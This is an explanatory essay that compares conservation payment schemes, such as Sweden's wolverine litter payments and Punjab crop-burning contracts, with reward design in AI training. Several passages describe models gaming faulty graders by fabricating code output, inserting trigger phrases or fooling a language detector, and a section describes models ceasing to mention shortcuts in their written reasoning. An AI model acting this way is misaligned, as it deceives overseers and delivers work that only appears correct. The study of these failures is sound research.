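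Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to the post on Anthropic's accidents, guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to indirect pressure rather than to the accidents, partly because the models sometimes think in the answer itself. Redwood Research warns that keeping graders away from the reasoning might not be enough to keep it reliable. A new model may also inherit earlier models' omissions by learning from text they wrote.

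### The unenrolled parcel

Anthropic's chat-only safety training is the closest match for the forest owner who enrols some parcels and clears the rest. The model behaved better on the tasks the training covered but continued to misbehave on others. Widening the range of tasks helped, much as full enrolment did in Chiapas. The cases differ in that the owner left out the parcels she already planned to clear, whereas the developer, not the model, chose what the safety training covered.

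Penalising a model's written reasoning fits the comparison with leakage less closely. An owner who shifts her clearing cuts down different trees, whereas Google's model was already taking shortcuts in its solutions, and the clearest change was that it mentioned them less often. By the standard applied to the forests, only additional shortcuts caused by the penalty would count as leakage. The drop in mentions of existing shortcuts is more like what would happen if a landholder kept a logbook for the payer and lost money for every entry about felling, since she would probably stop recording the felling before she stopped doing it.

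A developer who penalises a model's written reasoning also loses some of the evidence needed to find unmentioned shortcuts. Researchers in Mexico and Uganda didn't have this problem when they looked for forest clearing on unenrolled parcels, because satellites can photograph those parcels as easily as enrolled ones.

A model can also stop mentioning shortcuts without making anything like a landholder's decision. OpenAI has found that models generally struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, even when told to. There are exceptions, and Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than all current models. But even a model without this control could stop mentioning shortcuts, because the algorithm needs only a few attempts that happen to leave the mention out. A model that could plan what to leave out would be more like the landholder, and it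 might stop mentioning shortcuts sooner and leave out more.

In training, the equivalent of full enrolment is to check the code and the model's tool use for shortcuts, or to have an overseer approve actions before their results are known. Grading more of the reasoning would not be a substitute. Reasoning that no reward depends on can serve as a separate check, much as the bird records did in Lower Saxony.

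## Swedish wolverines: paying for a result that became hard to count

Satellite images can show whether a forest owner has felled her trees, but there is no comparable way to find out who has killed a wolverine in the mountains of northern Sweden. The wolverine, a large relative of the weasel, feeds mainly on semi-domestic reindeer there, which belong to Indigenous Sámi herders and graze freely over vast areas. *Performance Payments for Groups* (Zabel, Bostedt and Engel, 2013) cites an estimate that each wolverine kills 40 reindeer a year. Sweden has protected the species since 1969, but these losses gave herders a reason to ignore the law.

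Until 1996 the state compensated herders for killed reindeer whose carcasses they could find. Zabel and Holm-Müller (2008) blame the poor record of such schemes on slow payment, high administrative costs, mistrust and moral hazard (a herder who can claim for losses has less reason to prevent them). Sweden then switched to paying Sámi herding communities for live wolverines. A community receives money for each documented reproduction, which staff and herders confirm by tracking in the snow to find a breeding female's den or cubs. The payment doesn't depend on how many reindeer the community has lost, so guarding them well doesn't reduce it.

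For the first few years the government divided a fixed sum among the year's litters, so each new litter reduced the payment for the others. In 2002 it began paying a set rate of 200,000 kronor per litter (about US$30,000 in 2013). Officials intended this to be slightly more than the cost of the damage they expected a predator to do in its lifetime.

An action-based contract would have had to pay people for not killing wolverines, which nobody could have verified. Litters were easier to verify, at least while winters were reliably snowy.

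### Why breeding females survived

Persson, Rauset and Chapron (2015) evaluated the scheme in *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery*, using data from 95 adult wolverines that carried radio transmitters at some point between 1996 and 2011.

| | Adult females | Adult males |
|---|---|---|
| Animals followed | 62 | 33 |
| Yearly risk of illegal killing (%) | 8 | 21 |
| Yearly risk of natural death (%) | 7 | 3 |

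The difference in illegal killing is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in natural deaths could be. Over the scheme's first decade at the full rate, documented reproductions in Sweden rose by about 8 per cent a year, from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012.

Persson and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much the females' lower risk mattered. With the observed risks, the simulated population grew by 6 per cent a year. When females faced the same 21 per cent risk as males, it shrank by 3 per cent a year. Over ten years, 100 wolverines would become about 180 in the first case and 74 in the second.

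The simulation assumes that, without the payment, females would have faced the same risk as males. This could understate the females' risk if the scheme made people more tolerant of all wolverines, or overstate it if the scheme led poachers to kill males instead of females. Records from before 1996 are too poor to settle the matter, although people often dug out dens in those years to kill females and their cubs, and nobody has reported an attempt since.

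Males might also be easier to kill. To test this, Persson and colleagues looked at 709 wolverines that hunters, trappers and officials had killed legally in Norway. Half were male, which they took to mean that neither sex is easier to kill. But this follows only if half the living wolverines were male too. Milleret, Dupont and colleagues (2024), in *Estimates of wolverine density and abundance in Norrbotten county in Sweden*, put the population of Sweden's northernmost county at about 139 females and 75 males. If Norway had a similar ratio, each male there was nearly twice as likely as each female to be killed this way, and part of the Swedish difference may not be due to payments. Persson and colleagues also cite North American research that found no difference in survival between the sexes where people trapped wolverines, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the sex ratio.

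They also compare Sweden with Finland, which has reindeer herding and strict legal protection but compensates herders for losses instead. Very few wolverines breed in the Finnish herding area. This is only weak evidence for the Swedish scheme, because Finnish Lapland has much less of the high mountain terrain that wolverines prefer.

### Money or rangers

To count litters, staff search the mountains around likely dens from March to May, when good light and snow would also help a poacher. A poacher near a den therefore risks meeting a ranger as well as costing the community 200,000 kronor. Persson and colleagues could not separate the effect of the payment from that of the rangers' presence, and they say it is unclear how the scheme would work if monitoring did not require so much time near dens.

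The uncertainty matters for anyone copying the scheme. A country that paid the same amount but counted wolverines with remote cameras might get much less protection for its money. Another might get much of the benefit by sending out rangers without making the payments.

### What a payment for litters leaves out

Population growth depends more on breeding females than on any other group, so the payment goes where it does most for the population. Males matter less because one male can mate with several females. In the simulation, the chance that a female finds a mate is:

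P = the smaller of 1 and (4.38 × adult males ÷ adult females)

(The paper has "max", which must be an error for "min", since a probability can't exceed 1.) Every female can therefore find a mate as long as there is at least one adult male for every 4.4 adult females. Above that ratio, losing a male doesn't reduce a community's payment and probably saves some reindeer.

The payment also gives no immediate reward for sparing a female that is too young to breed or has no cubs this year, though she may earn the community money later. Sparing males affects a community's earnings only when they are so scarce that the number of litters starts to fall. Until then, the payment leaves males out, just as the robot's reward left out the vase.

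### Sharing the payment

The state pays the community, whose members decide how to use the money. Zabel and colleagues interviewed representatives of 50 communities in 2008. On average, communities passed 44 per cent of the money to individual herders, usually in proportion to herd size, and spent the rest on shared costs such as fences and helicopters.

Sharing the payment weakens each herder's incentive to spare predators. A herder who kills one keeps all the reindeer he saves but loses only his share of the payment. An equal share of 200,000 kronor is 40,000 kronor in a community with five herding businesses and 4,000 in one with fifty.

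Zabel and colleagues found signs of this for lynx, which the scheme also covers. Other things being equal, a community with ten more businesses had about six fewer documented lynx reproductions between 1996 and 2006. But larger communities also gave more of the money directly to herders, and direct payment was associated with more lynx. Combining their estimates suggests that the extra direct payment offset about two of the six.

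For wolverines, the area of mountain land explained about three-quarters of the variation between communities, and social factors such as group size added nothing significant. Zabel and colleagues attribute the difference between wolverines and lynx to hunting permits. Officials granted permits fairly freely for lynx, so communities could choose between hunting and being paid, but rarely granted them for wolverines.

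They also concluded that herders had largely refrained from poaching wolverines, which is hard to reconcile with the radio records. If poachers killed a similar share of the animals everywhere, mountainous communities would still have the most wolverines, so the pattern across communities can't show that poaching was rare.

### Fewer wolverines or fewer dens found

In *The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments*, Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson (2026) studied the scheme again using nearly thirty years of monitoring data and interviews from Norrbotten, the county in the DNA survey. They found that the region's recovery had reversed after the scheme's earlier success.

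Norrbotten had two-thirds of Sweden's documented reproductions in the early 2000s and now has less than one-third, according to the University of York's *One of the world's most famous wildlife coexistence schemes falls short* (2026). Its share could have fallen even if wolverines there didn't decline, because the species was spreading south at the same time. For example, two-thirds of the 57 reproductions in 2002 would be 38, and one-third of the 125 in 2012 would be about 42.

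The den counts are also unreliable. Milder winters and poor snow make tracks and dens harder to find, so surveys have probably missed more litters in recent years. *Beskattningsmodell för järv* (Andrén, Aronsson and Persson, 2025), a forecast that helps officials set hunting quotas, leaves out Norrbotten's den counts for 2016, 2021 and 2023 because snow and weather disrupted the searches. Nobody counted dens there in 2024.

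DNA gives a better estimate of the current population. Milleret and colleagues estimated that Norrbotten had between 206 and 222 wolverines in the winter of 2023/24. Andrén and colleagues use another DNA-based estimate for 2024, of 211 to 230. The county's official minimum is 220, which is within both ranges, so the county may or may not be meeting it.

These figures can't show a trend on their own. The estimate for the previous winter was lower, at 157 to 211, but researchers had predicted it from other data because nobody had surveyed the county thoroughly that year. Milleret and colleagues warn that the two estimates are hard to compare. The apparent increase may come entirely from the better survey.

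Andrén and colleagues fitted a model to the usable den counts and DNA estimates from 2014 to 2024. They estimated that without legal hunting, Norrbotten's wolverines would have increased by about 6.5 per cent a year (range 1.4 to 11.7 per cent). But the model assumes a constant underlying growth rate, so it would not reveal a recent fall in that rate.

*Crisis for Sweden’s celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026), a summary from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, reports that the 2026 study's researchers think there has been a real decline of uncertain size. The decline has probably not undone the whole recovery. The government treats 90 reproductions as equivalent to about 400 wolverines. At that ratio, Norrbotten's 38 reproductions in 2002 would mean roughly 170 animals, fewer than the DNA surveys found in 2024. Nationally, the estimated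 population of 642 to 690 wolverines is above the target reference level of 600.

It is also unclear how far the scheme's problems caused the decline. Pettersson and colleagues say only that the loss of legitimacy coincided with the decline. The radio records in the 2015 study end in 2011, so they can't show whether poachers have since begun killing more females.

### The price of success

The payment stayed at 200,000 kronor for two decades while reindeer meat prices and living costs rose, and its real value roughly halved. Swedish law requires the state to adjust it every year to reflect actual costs. The University of York reports that, by the Sámi Parliament's calculation, the law now requires at least 480,000 kronor. In 2024 the government added only 25,000, which left the payment at less than half that amount.

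Missed litters reduce the payment further. Ordinary measurement noise can raise a payment as well as lower it, but here the errors run mostly one way, because staff are far more likely to miss a real den than to record one that doesn't exist. On average, a community earns:

payment per litter = official rate × share of litters documented

Suppose surveys found every litter in 2002 but only 70 per cent two decades later, just before the increase. The average payment per litter would have fallen from 200,000 to 140,000 kronor, worth about 70,000 in 2002 money. The incentive to protect a breeding female would have fallen by about two-thirds without any cut in the official rate.

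Success also makes the scheme more expensive. At 200,000 kronor each, 57 reproductions would cost 11.4 million kronor and 125 would cost 25 million. More wolverines also kill more reindeer, so if the state holds the rate down to limit its bill, herders bear more of the cost of the recovery. SLU reports that many of the herders interviewed felt the state did everything it could to avoid paying, and called themselves "carnivore breeders rather than meat producers". Officials had also rejected many clear sightings of wolverines because of strict documentation rules.

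Another interview study, *Investigating conservation performance payments alongside human–wildlife conflicts* (Kaiser, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), found similar complaints about uncertain counts and low payments. It argues that disputes over numbers partly hide wider conflicts, including the damage that forestry and mining do to reindeer herding. Everyone interviewed still valued the scheme's basic design. Better counts and higher payments would therefore address real grievances, but probably not all.

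The grader used to train a model can also become less reliable. DeepSeek found this when its model began to write proofs with errors that the old grader missed. The model's own progress caused that problem, whereas the snow would have got worse whatever the herders did. Herders who distrust the count may stop cooperating with it, but a training algorithm keeps optimizing for the scores even when they are wrong.

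### Counting wolverines from their droppings

Sweden is moving from counting litters to identifying individual wolverines by DNA. Pettersson (2024), in *Don't forget to pick up after your wolverine!*, describes following a ranger by snowmobile at about −20°C to collect droppings, which are then posted to a laboratory. Viltskadecenter, the wildlife damage centre at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU), has reviewed a trial of new field instructions from the 2024/25 season.

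In Norrbotten, the 2023/24 survey produced 1,417 usable samples from 227 wolverines, some of which lived mainly outside the county. Milleret and colleagues estimate that the survey detected 94 to 99 per cent of the wolverines living in the county. Collecting samples may depend less on the weather than searching for dens does, though collectors still follow tracks in the snow.

Dividing the animals among communities is harder, because a wolverine's range can cross several grazing areas. Milleret and colleagues estimated each animal's range and divided its count among the areas by how much time it probably spent in each. A wolverine that spends 60 per cent of its time in one area and 40 per cent in another adds 0.6 to the first area's count and 0.4 to the second's. The estimates are fairly precise for communities with many wolverines, such as Semisjaur-Njarg, with 32 to 40. The estimate for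 Saarivuoma is 1 to 6, so a payment based on the higher figure would be six times one based on the lower.

The count also depends partly on the people who are paid based on it. Some communities were unwilling or unable to collect samples, and the statistical model had to account for that. Trust therefore matters for running the survey as well as for fairness.

Paying for individuals would change how much each animal is worth to a community. At about 4.4 wolverines per reproduction, the present payment of 225,000 kronor per reproduction works out to about 51,000 per animal. Losing a breeding female would then cost a community about 51,000 kronor that year instead of 225,000, and losing a male would also cost it about 51,000. Females would still be worth somewhat more in the long run, since their cubs would count from the age of one. But Persson, who worked on both the 2015 and 2026 studies,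 warns that protection for females and cubs may weaken.

Replacing den searches with the DNA survey may also change where rangers spend their time. The survey ran from October to mid-May and covered the whole county, so rangers may spend less of the spring near the dens, where their presence seems to have deterred poachers.

The laboratory test also identifies each animal's sex, so the state could pay more for females than for males. That would restore part of the old incentive, but a community would still earn no more that year for a female with cubs than for one without.

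## Faulty graders: how much of a training gain is owed to the reward

When a Swedish survey misses a wolverine's den, herders lose money they have earned. An automatic grader makes the same kind of mistake when it rejects a correct answer, but it can also accept a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that which error a grader usually makes depends on what it checks and who built it.

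Programs that compare a model's answer with a stored one err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for example because they don't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, one such program rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same set rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. Some model graders accept a single colon as an answer. Tests of computer code also tend to accept wrong solutions, because they try only some of the possible inputs.

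### What random errors do to the reward

Let p be the share of a policy's answers that are correct, a the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. Suppose first that the errors are random, so that a and b are the same for every answer. Correct answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a:

expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

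With a = 0.05, b = 0.20 and p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.50. If training raises p by 0.10, to 0.7, the expected reward rises by only 0.075, to 0.575. As long as a + b is below 1, a more accurate policy earns more than a less accurate one. At exactly 1 every policy earns the same, and above 1 less accurate policies earn more.

Random errors weaken the signal. In the example, a correct answer earns on average only 0.75 more than a wrong one, instead of 1. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same factor matters when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as DeepSeek's does. By the paper's formula, the gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from about 2.0 standard deviations to 1.5.

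Now suppose the model sometimes writes a phrase that makes the grader accept any answer. An output with the phrase earns 1.0. A policy that solved every problem without the phrase would average only 0.80, because the grader rejects a fifth of correct answers. A policy that always used the phrase would score higher, even if it solved nothing.

The formula fails here because a is no longer fixed but climbs towards 1 as the trick spreads. Testing the grader beforehand would give little warning, because if one wrong answer in 1,000 contains the phrase, a is about 0.051 instead of 0.050. But each output with the phrase earns 0.50 more than the average, while a typical correct answer earns 0.30 more, so training reinforces the trick from the first time it appears.

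### Graders with deliberate faults

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of random grading errors by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems. The model solved 12.8 per cent of the test problems before training and 20.8 per cent after training with an accurate grader. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, it reached 18.6 per cent. With both at 0.5, it reached only 13.4 per cent, and with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, it fell to 0.16 per cent.

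Their theory predicts that any grader with a + b below 1 leads to the same final accuracy, only more slowly, but the runs were too short to test this. The runs did show that false acceptances can do more harm than the formula suggests. When the grader rejected 70 per cent of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, accuracy reached 16.0 per cent. When it accepted 70 per cent of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones, accuracy reached only 14.6 per cent, although 1 − a − b is 0.3 in both cases. This is probably because the model's answers were mostly wrong at the start, so only about 17 per cent of the initial rewards would have gone to correct programs in the second case, compared with all of them in the first.

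Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that a model can learn to exploit. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models got about 20 per cent right at the start.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B, correct after training (%) | OLMo3-7B, correct after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
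| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two trigger words had such different effects because of the behaviour that accompanied each. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. This did little harm in itself, but once nearly every output earned the reward, the models had almost nothing left to learn from. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run, made up its output and gave that as the answer.

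A phrase that was rare at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear during training. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the fault didn't affect it.

The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much a faulty grader harmed training. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses to accept only those on one side of the right answer. It then made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. When the grader accepted "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited it and learned almost normally.

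Models can also learn to avoid false rejections. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at the sums.

It also matters whether errors affect one output or the whole group that the algorithm compares. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems and reversed some of the test results. Reversing every result in a group makes that group push the model in the wrong direction. If this happens to 10 per cent of groups, the average push is still 80 per cent of normal strength. The model's best score in that case was 0.891, compared with 0.900 with accurate tests. Reversing the results of 10 per cent of individual outputs lowered the best score to 0.864. Most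 of these comparisons used only one or two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a grader of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. This drop is larger than the one caused by random group errors at a rate of 30 per cent, but the two graders differed in the kind of mistakes they made as well as the number.

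Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points when the grader reversed its rewards on 40 per cent of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent. They also report that a policy exploited a flaw nobody had planted. A model grader tended to approve phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and after the policy was trained against it, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".

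Using an accurate grader occasionally can help. When Egashira and colleagues used one for every tenth training step, models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trick but learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Gains from a random reward

An accurate reward can account for little of an improvement, just as most of the extra Swiss money was a windfall. The clearest evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind DeepSeekMath-V2). The team used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already seen a great deal of mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500.

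| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward carried no information about the answers, yet it produced 74 per cent of the gain from the correct reward. If the random run shows what would have happened without that information, only 7.7 points of the correct reward's 29.1-point gain were additional.

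The result didn't carry over to other families of models. OLMo2 improved substantially only with the correct reward, and random or incorrect rewards either didn't help most Llama models or made them worse. Even for Qwen, the effect nearly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The correct reward had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

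It is odd that a random reward has any effect, because it is unrelated to the output and the increases and decreases it causes in a token's probability should cancel out on average. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent, because that would take it above 1, so the limit can block decreases but never increases. Over many updates, behaviour that was already common in the model becomes more common.

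For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time and answers without it 28.0 per cent. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code from 65 per cent to about 90 per cent or more. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, a rise from 65 to 90 per cent would have added only about 8 points, and using code every time would have added only 11.5. Something else must account for much of the 21.4-point gain.

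### Leaked problems and low starting scores

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data may have included the MATH-500 test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, the model could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the model on newly generated calculations. It improved steadily with correct rewards, but random and incorrect rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internal workings of Qwen models and argues that spurious rewards make them retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

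*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both main explanations. It argues that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal, and that random rewards can improve strong models from other families, where leaked problems are a less likely cause. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Still, the results on new problems show that much of the gain on MATH-500 was specific to that test.

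Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat better prompting, which needs no training. By that standard, a gain of 21.4 points is unimpressive.

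The result for incorrect answers has a simpler problem, because some of those answers were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the training answers that Shao and colleagues had labelled incorrect and found that 16.4 per cent were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. When Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and retrained the model, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct answers, and about the same as when rewarded for format alone. Their finding doesn't affect the result for the random reward, which used no answers.

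### New abilities or more frequent ones

Shao and colleagues suggested that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had tested that idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

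pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and training makes it always solve the first and never the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 26 to 50 per cent, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

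Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. On another set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more within 128 attempts before training than after. Given enough attempts, the original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

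With that many attempts, a model might reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems that the original model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that current training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve.

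A model that succeeds on the first attempt is still more useful than one that succeeds once in 256 attempts, unless the user can easily check the answers. Yue and colleagues dispute the separate claim that training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

Later studies found that training sometimes enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve others as training went on, so the gains did not show in the average. Zhu and Kang also found that training on correct answers increased the number of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve in several attempts.

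Failing 256 times doesn't show that success was impossible, though. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time. The model may have had some of the apparently new abilities before training, but succeeded very rarely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at each step. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it completes all of them about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Training on shorter problems could produce that improvement, even if the model had never solved the long problem. Whether the result counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

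*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds some evidence from inside models. It identified 13 features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end.

Bangera and Gupta (November 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of training on school problems. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take the 94.5 per cent starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge. They also found no improvement in how well the model's internal activity distinguished faulty reasoning from sound.

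But the second rise contradicts the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported, because the share of problems the model never solved fell from 5.5 to 3.1 per cent. The experiment also used a small model and easy problems, most of which the model could already solve, so there was little room for a new ability to appear.

These studies suggest that most of the measured gains in small open models come from more frequent use of existing abilities, and that training sometimes does more than that. Yue and colleagues presented their result as a limit of current methods and thought that longer training or interaction with an environment might overcome it.

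### Running the same training twice

A developer can keep a copy of the original model and train it again with a different reward, leaving everything else unchanged. The difference between the two results estimates what the reward contributed. A conservation agency can't both pay and not pay the same meadow owner in the same year. The closest it can get is a trial like the one in Uganda, which estimates an average effect across villages but not what any one owner would have done otherwise.

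The developer still has to decide what "without the reward" means. Giving every output the same reward is equivalent to no training. A random reward keeps the sampling and the updates but removes all information about the answers. A format reward also teaches the model to present its answer correctly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, each choice gives a different estimate of how much the correct reward added:

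| Compared with | Extra gain from the correct reward (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No training | 29.1 |
| A reward for format | 15.3 |
| A better prompt and no training | about 10 |
| A random reward | 7.7 |

All four are valid answers to different questions. A developer deciding whether to train the model at all should compare it with the better prompt, while one deciding whether to pay for accurate answers should compare it with the random and format rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to measure how much a model can already do before anyone tells it which answers are correct.

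Gupta and Joshi recommend running random and format rewards as a routine check, on more than one family of models and on problems written after the models' training data ended. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. New problems are needed because comparing the correct reward with a random one doesn't correct for leaked problems. If random training already brings out memorised answers, the correct reward has less to add, and the comparison understates what that reward would achieve on unfamiliar problems.

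Chance also affects the results, so one extra run may not be enough. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments three times, the final scores varied but the pattern held. Each repeat takes about as much computing as the original, which is practical for a model with a few billion parameters but may not be for the largest models. A developer may then have to run the comparison on a smaller model and assume that the larger one would respond the same way, even though random rewards had very different effects on Qwen, Llama and OLMo.

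## Crop burning in Punjab and a butterfly meadow in Germany: who bears the risk

When a grader rejects a correct answer, the model loses some reward and training slows a little. A farmer whose good work goes unrewarded may already have spent money on it, which is one reason to want a risk premium. A trial in northern India tested paying farmers part of the money upfront to make payment less uncertain.

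Most farmers in Punjab grow rice in summer and wheat in winter, with little time in between. Mechanical harvesters leave 20 to 30 centimetres of rice stalk standing, which farmers usually burn to clear the field. The smoke drifts as far as Delhi. By one estimate, burning crop residue caused 86,000 premature deaths in India in 2018. A court banned the practice in 2015, but officials seldom enforce the fines.

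### Money before the harvest

In 2019, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues offered farmers in randomly chosen Punjab villages contracts that paid them not to burn their fields (*Money (Not) to Burn*, 2025). The sample covered 171 villages and 1,668 farmers. The equipment most of these farmers had used the year before suggested that they had burned their fields. The standard contract paid only after an inspector confirmed that the farmer had burned nothing. The other contract promised 800 rupees (about US$10) an acre in total, but paid a quarter or half of it within days of signing. Farmers could keep this advance even if they burned everything.

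| | No contract | Standard contract | Part paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 51 | 58 | 62 |
| Paid in advance (rupees per acre) | – | 0 | 200 or 400 |
| Paid after inspection (rupees per acre) | – | 800 or 1,600 | 600 or 400 |
| Farmers who signed (%) | – | 72 | 72 |
| Farmers who passed inspection (%) | – | 8.5 | 18 |
| Rise in farmers who didn't burn (percentage points) | – | none detected | 8 |
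| Cost per extra unburned acre (rupees) | – | 5,157 | 4,050 |

The figures on burning come from satellite images, so they include farmers who never asked for an inspection. Farmers under the standard contract burned about as much as those with no contract. The 8.5 per cent who passed inspection would have left their fields unburned anyway, so their payments were a windfall. Among farmers who got an advance, the share who didn't burn was about 8 percentage points higher than the base of 9 or 10 per cent. The use of balers, which bundle the straw for removal, rose by about the same amount.

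The direct comparison between the two contracts is less certain. If they worked equally well, a gap in burning as large as the one in the satellite data would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The gap in the share of farmers who passed inspection is much less likely to be due to chance.

Both contracts paid for an unburned field. The trial varied the timing and certainty of payment, and it didn't compare payment for actions with payment for results.

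### Why a smaller reward worked better

Both versions of the contract with an advance had higher compliance than even the contract that paid 1,600 rupees an acre after inspection, although an advance that the farmer keeps whether or not he burns should weaken the incentive. Under the standard contract at 800 rupees an acre, a typical farmer with five acres of rice earns 4,000 rupees by not burning. If he has already received half, not burning earns him only another 2,000.

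One possible reason is distrust. Before the trial, only 13 per cent of the farmers said they entirely trusted the government, and 7 per cent said the same of charities. An advance gives farmers evidence that the payer intends to pay. After the trial, farmers who had been offered an advance were 7 percentage points more likely to say they had trusted the payer to deliver the rest.

That difference seems too small to explain the result. A farmer's expected reward for not burning is the amount still to come multiplied by how likely he thinks he is to receive it. If the advance cuts that amount from 800 to 400 rupees, he must think payment twice as likely to have the same incentive as before. A farmer who already thought payment more likely than not can't double his estimate. Jack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the high levels of trust in every group.

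The other possible explanation is that the advance eased a shortage of cash. Renting a baler costs about 1,000 rupees an acre, or 5,000 for this farmer, and fewer than half of the sample had that much in savings. An advance of 2,000 rupees would cover part of the rent when he needs it. But farmers in both groups gave cash shortages similar importance, and the advance didn't work noticeably better for those who were short of money or trust at the start. It is therefore still unclear why the advance worked. The farmers may have felt they owed something in return, but the trial didn't test this.

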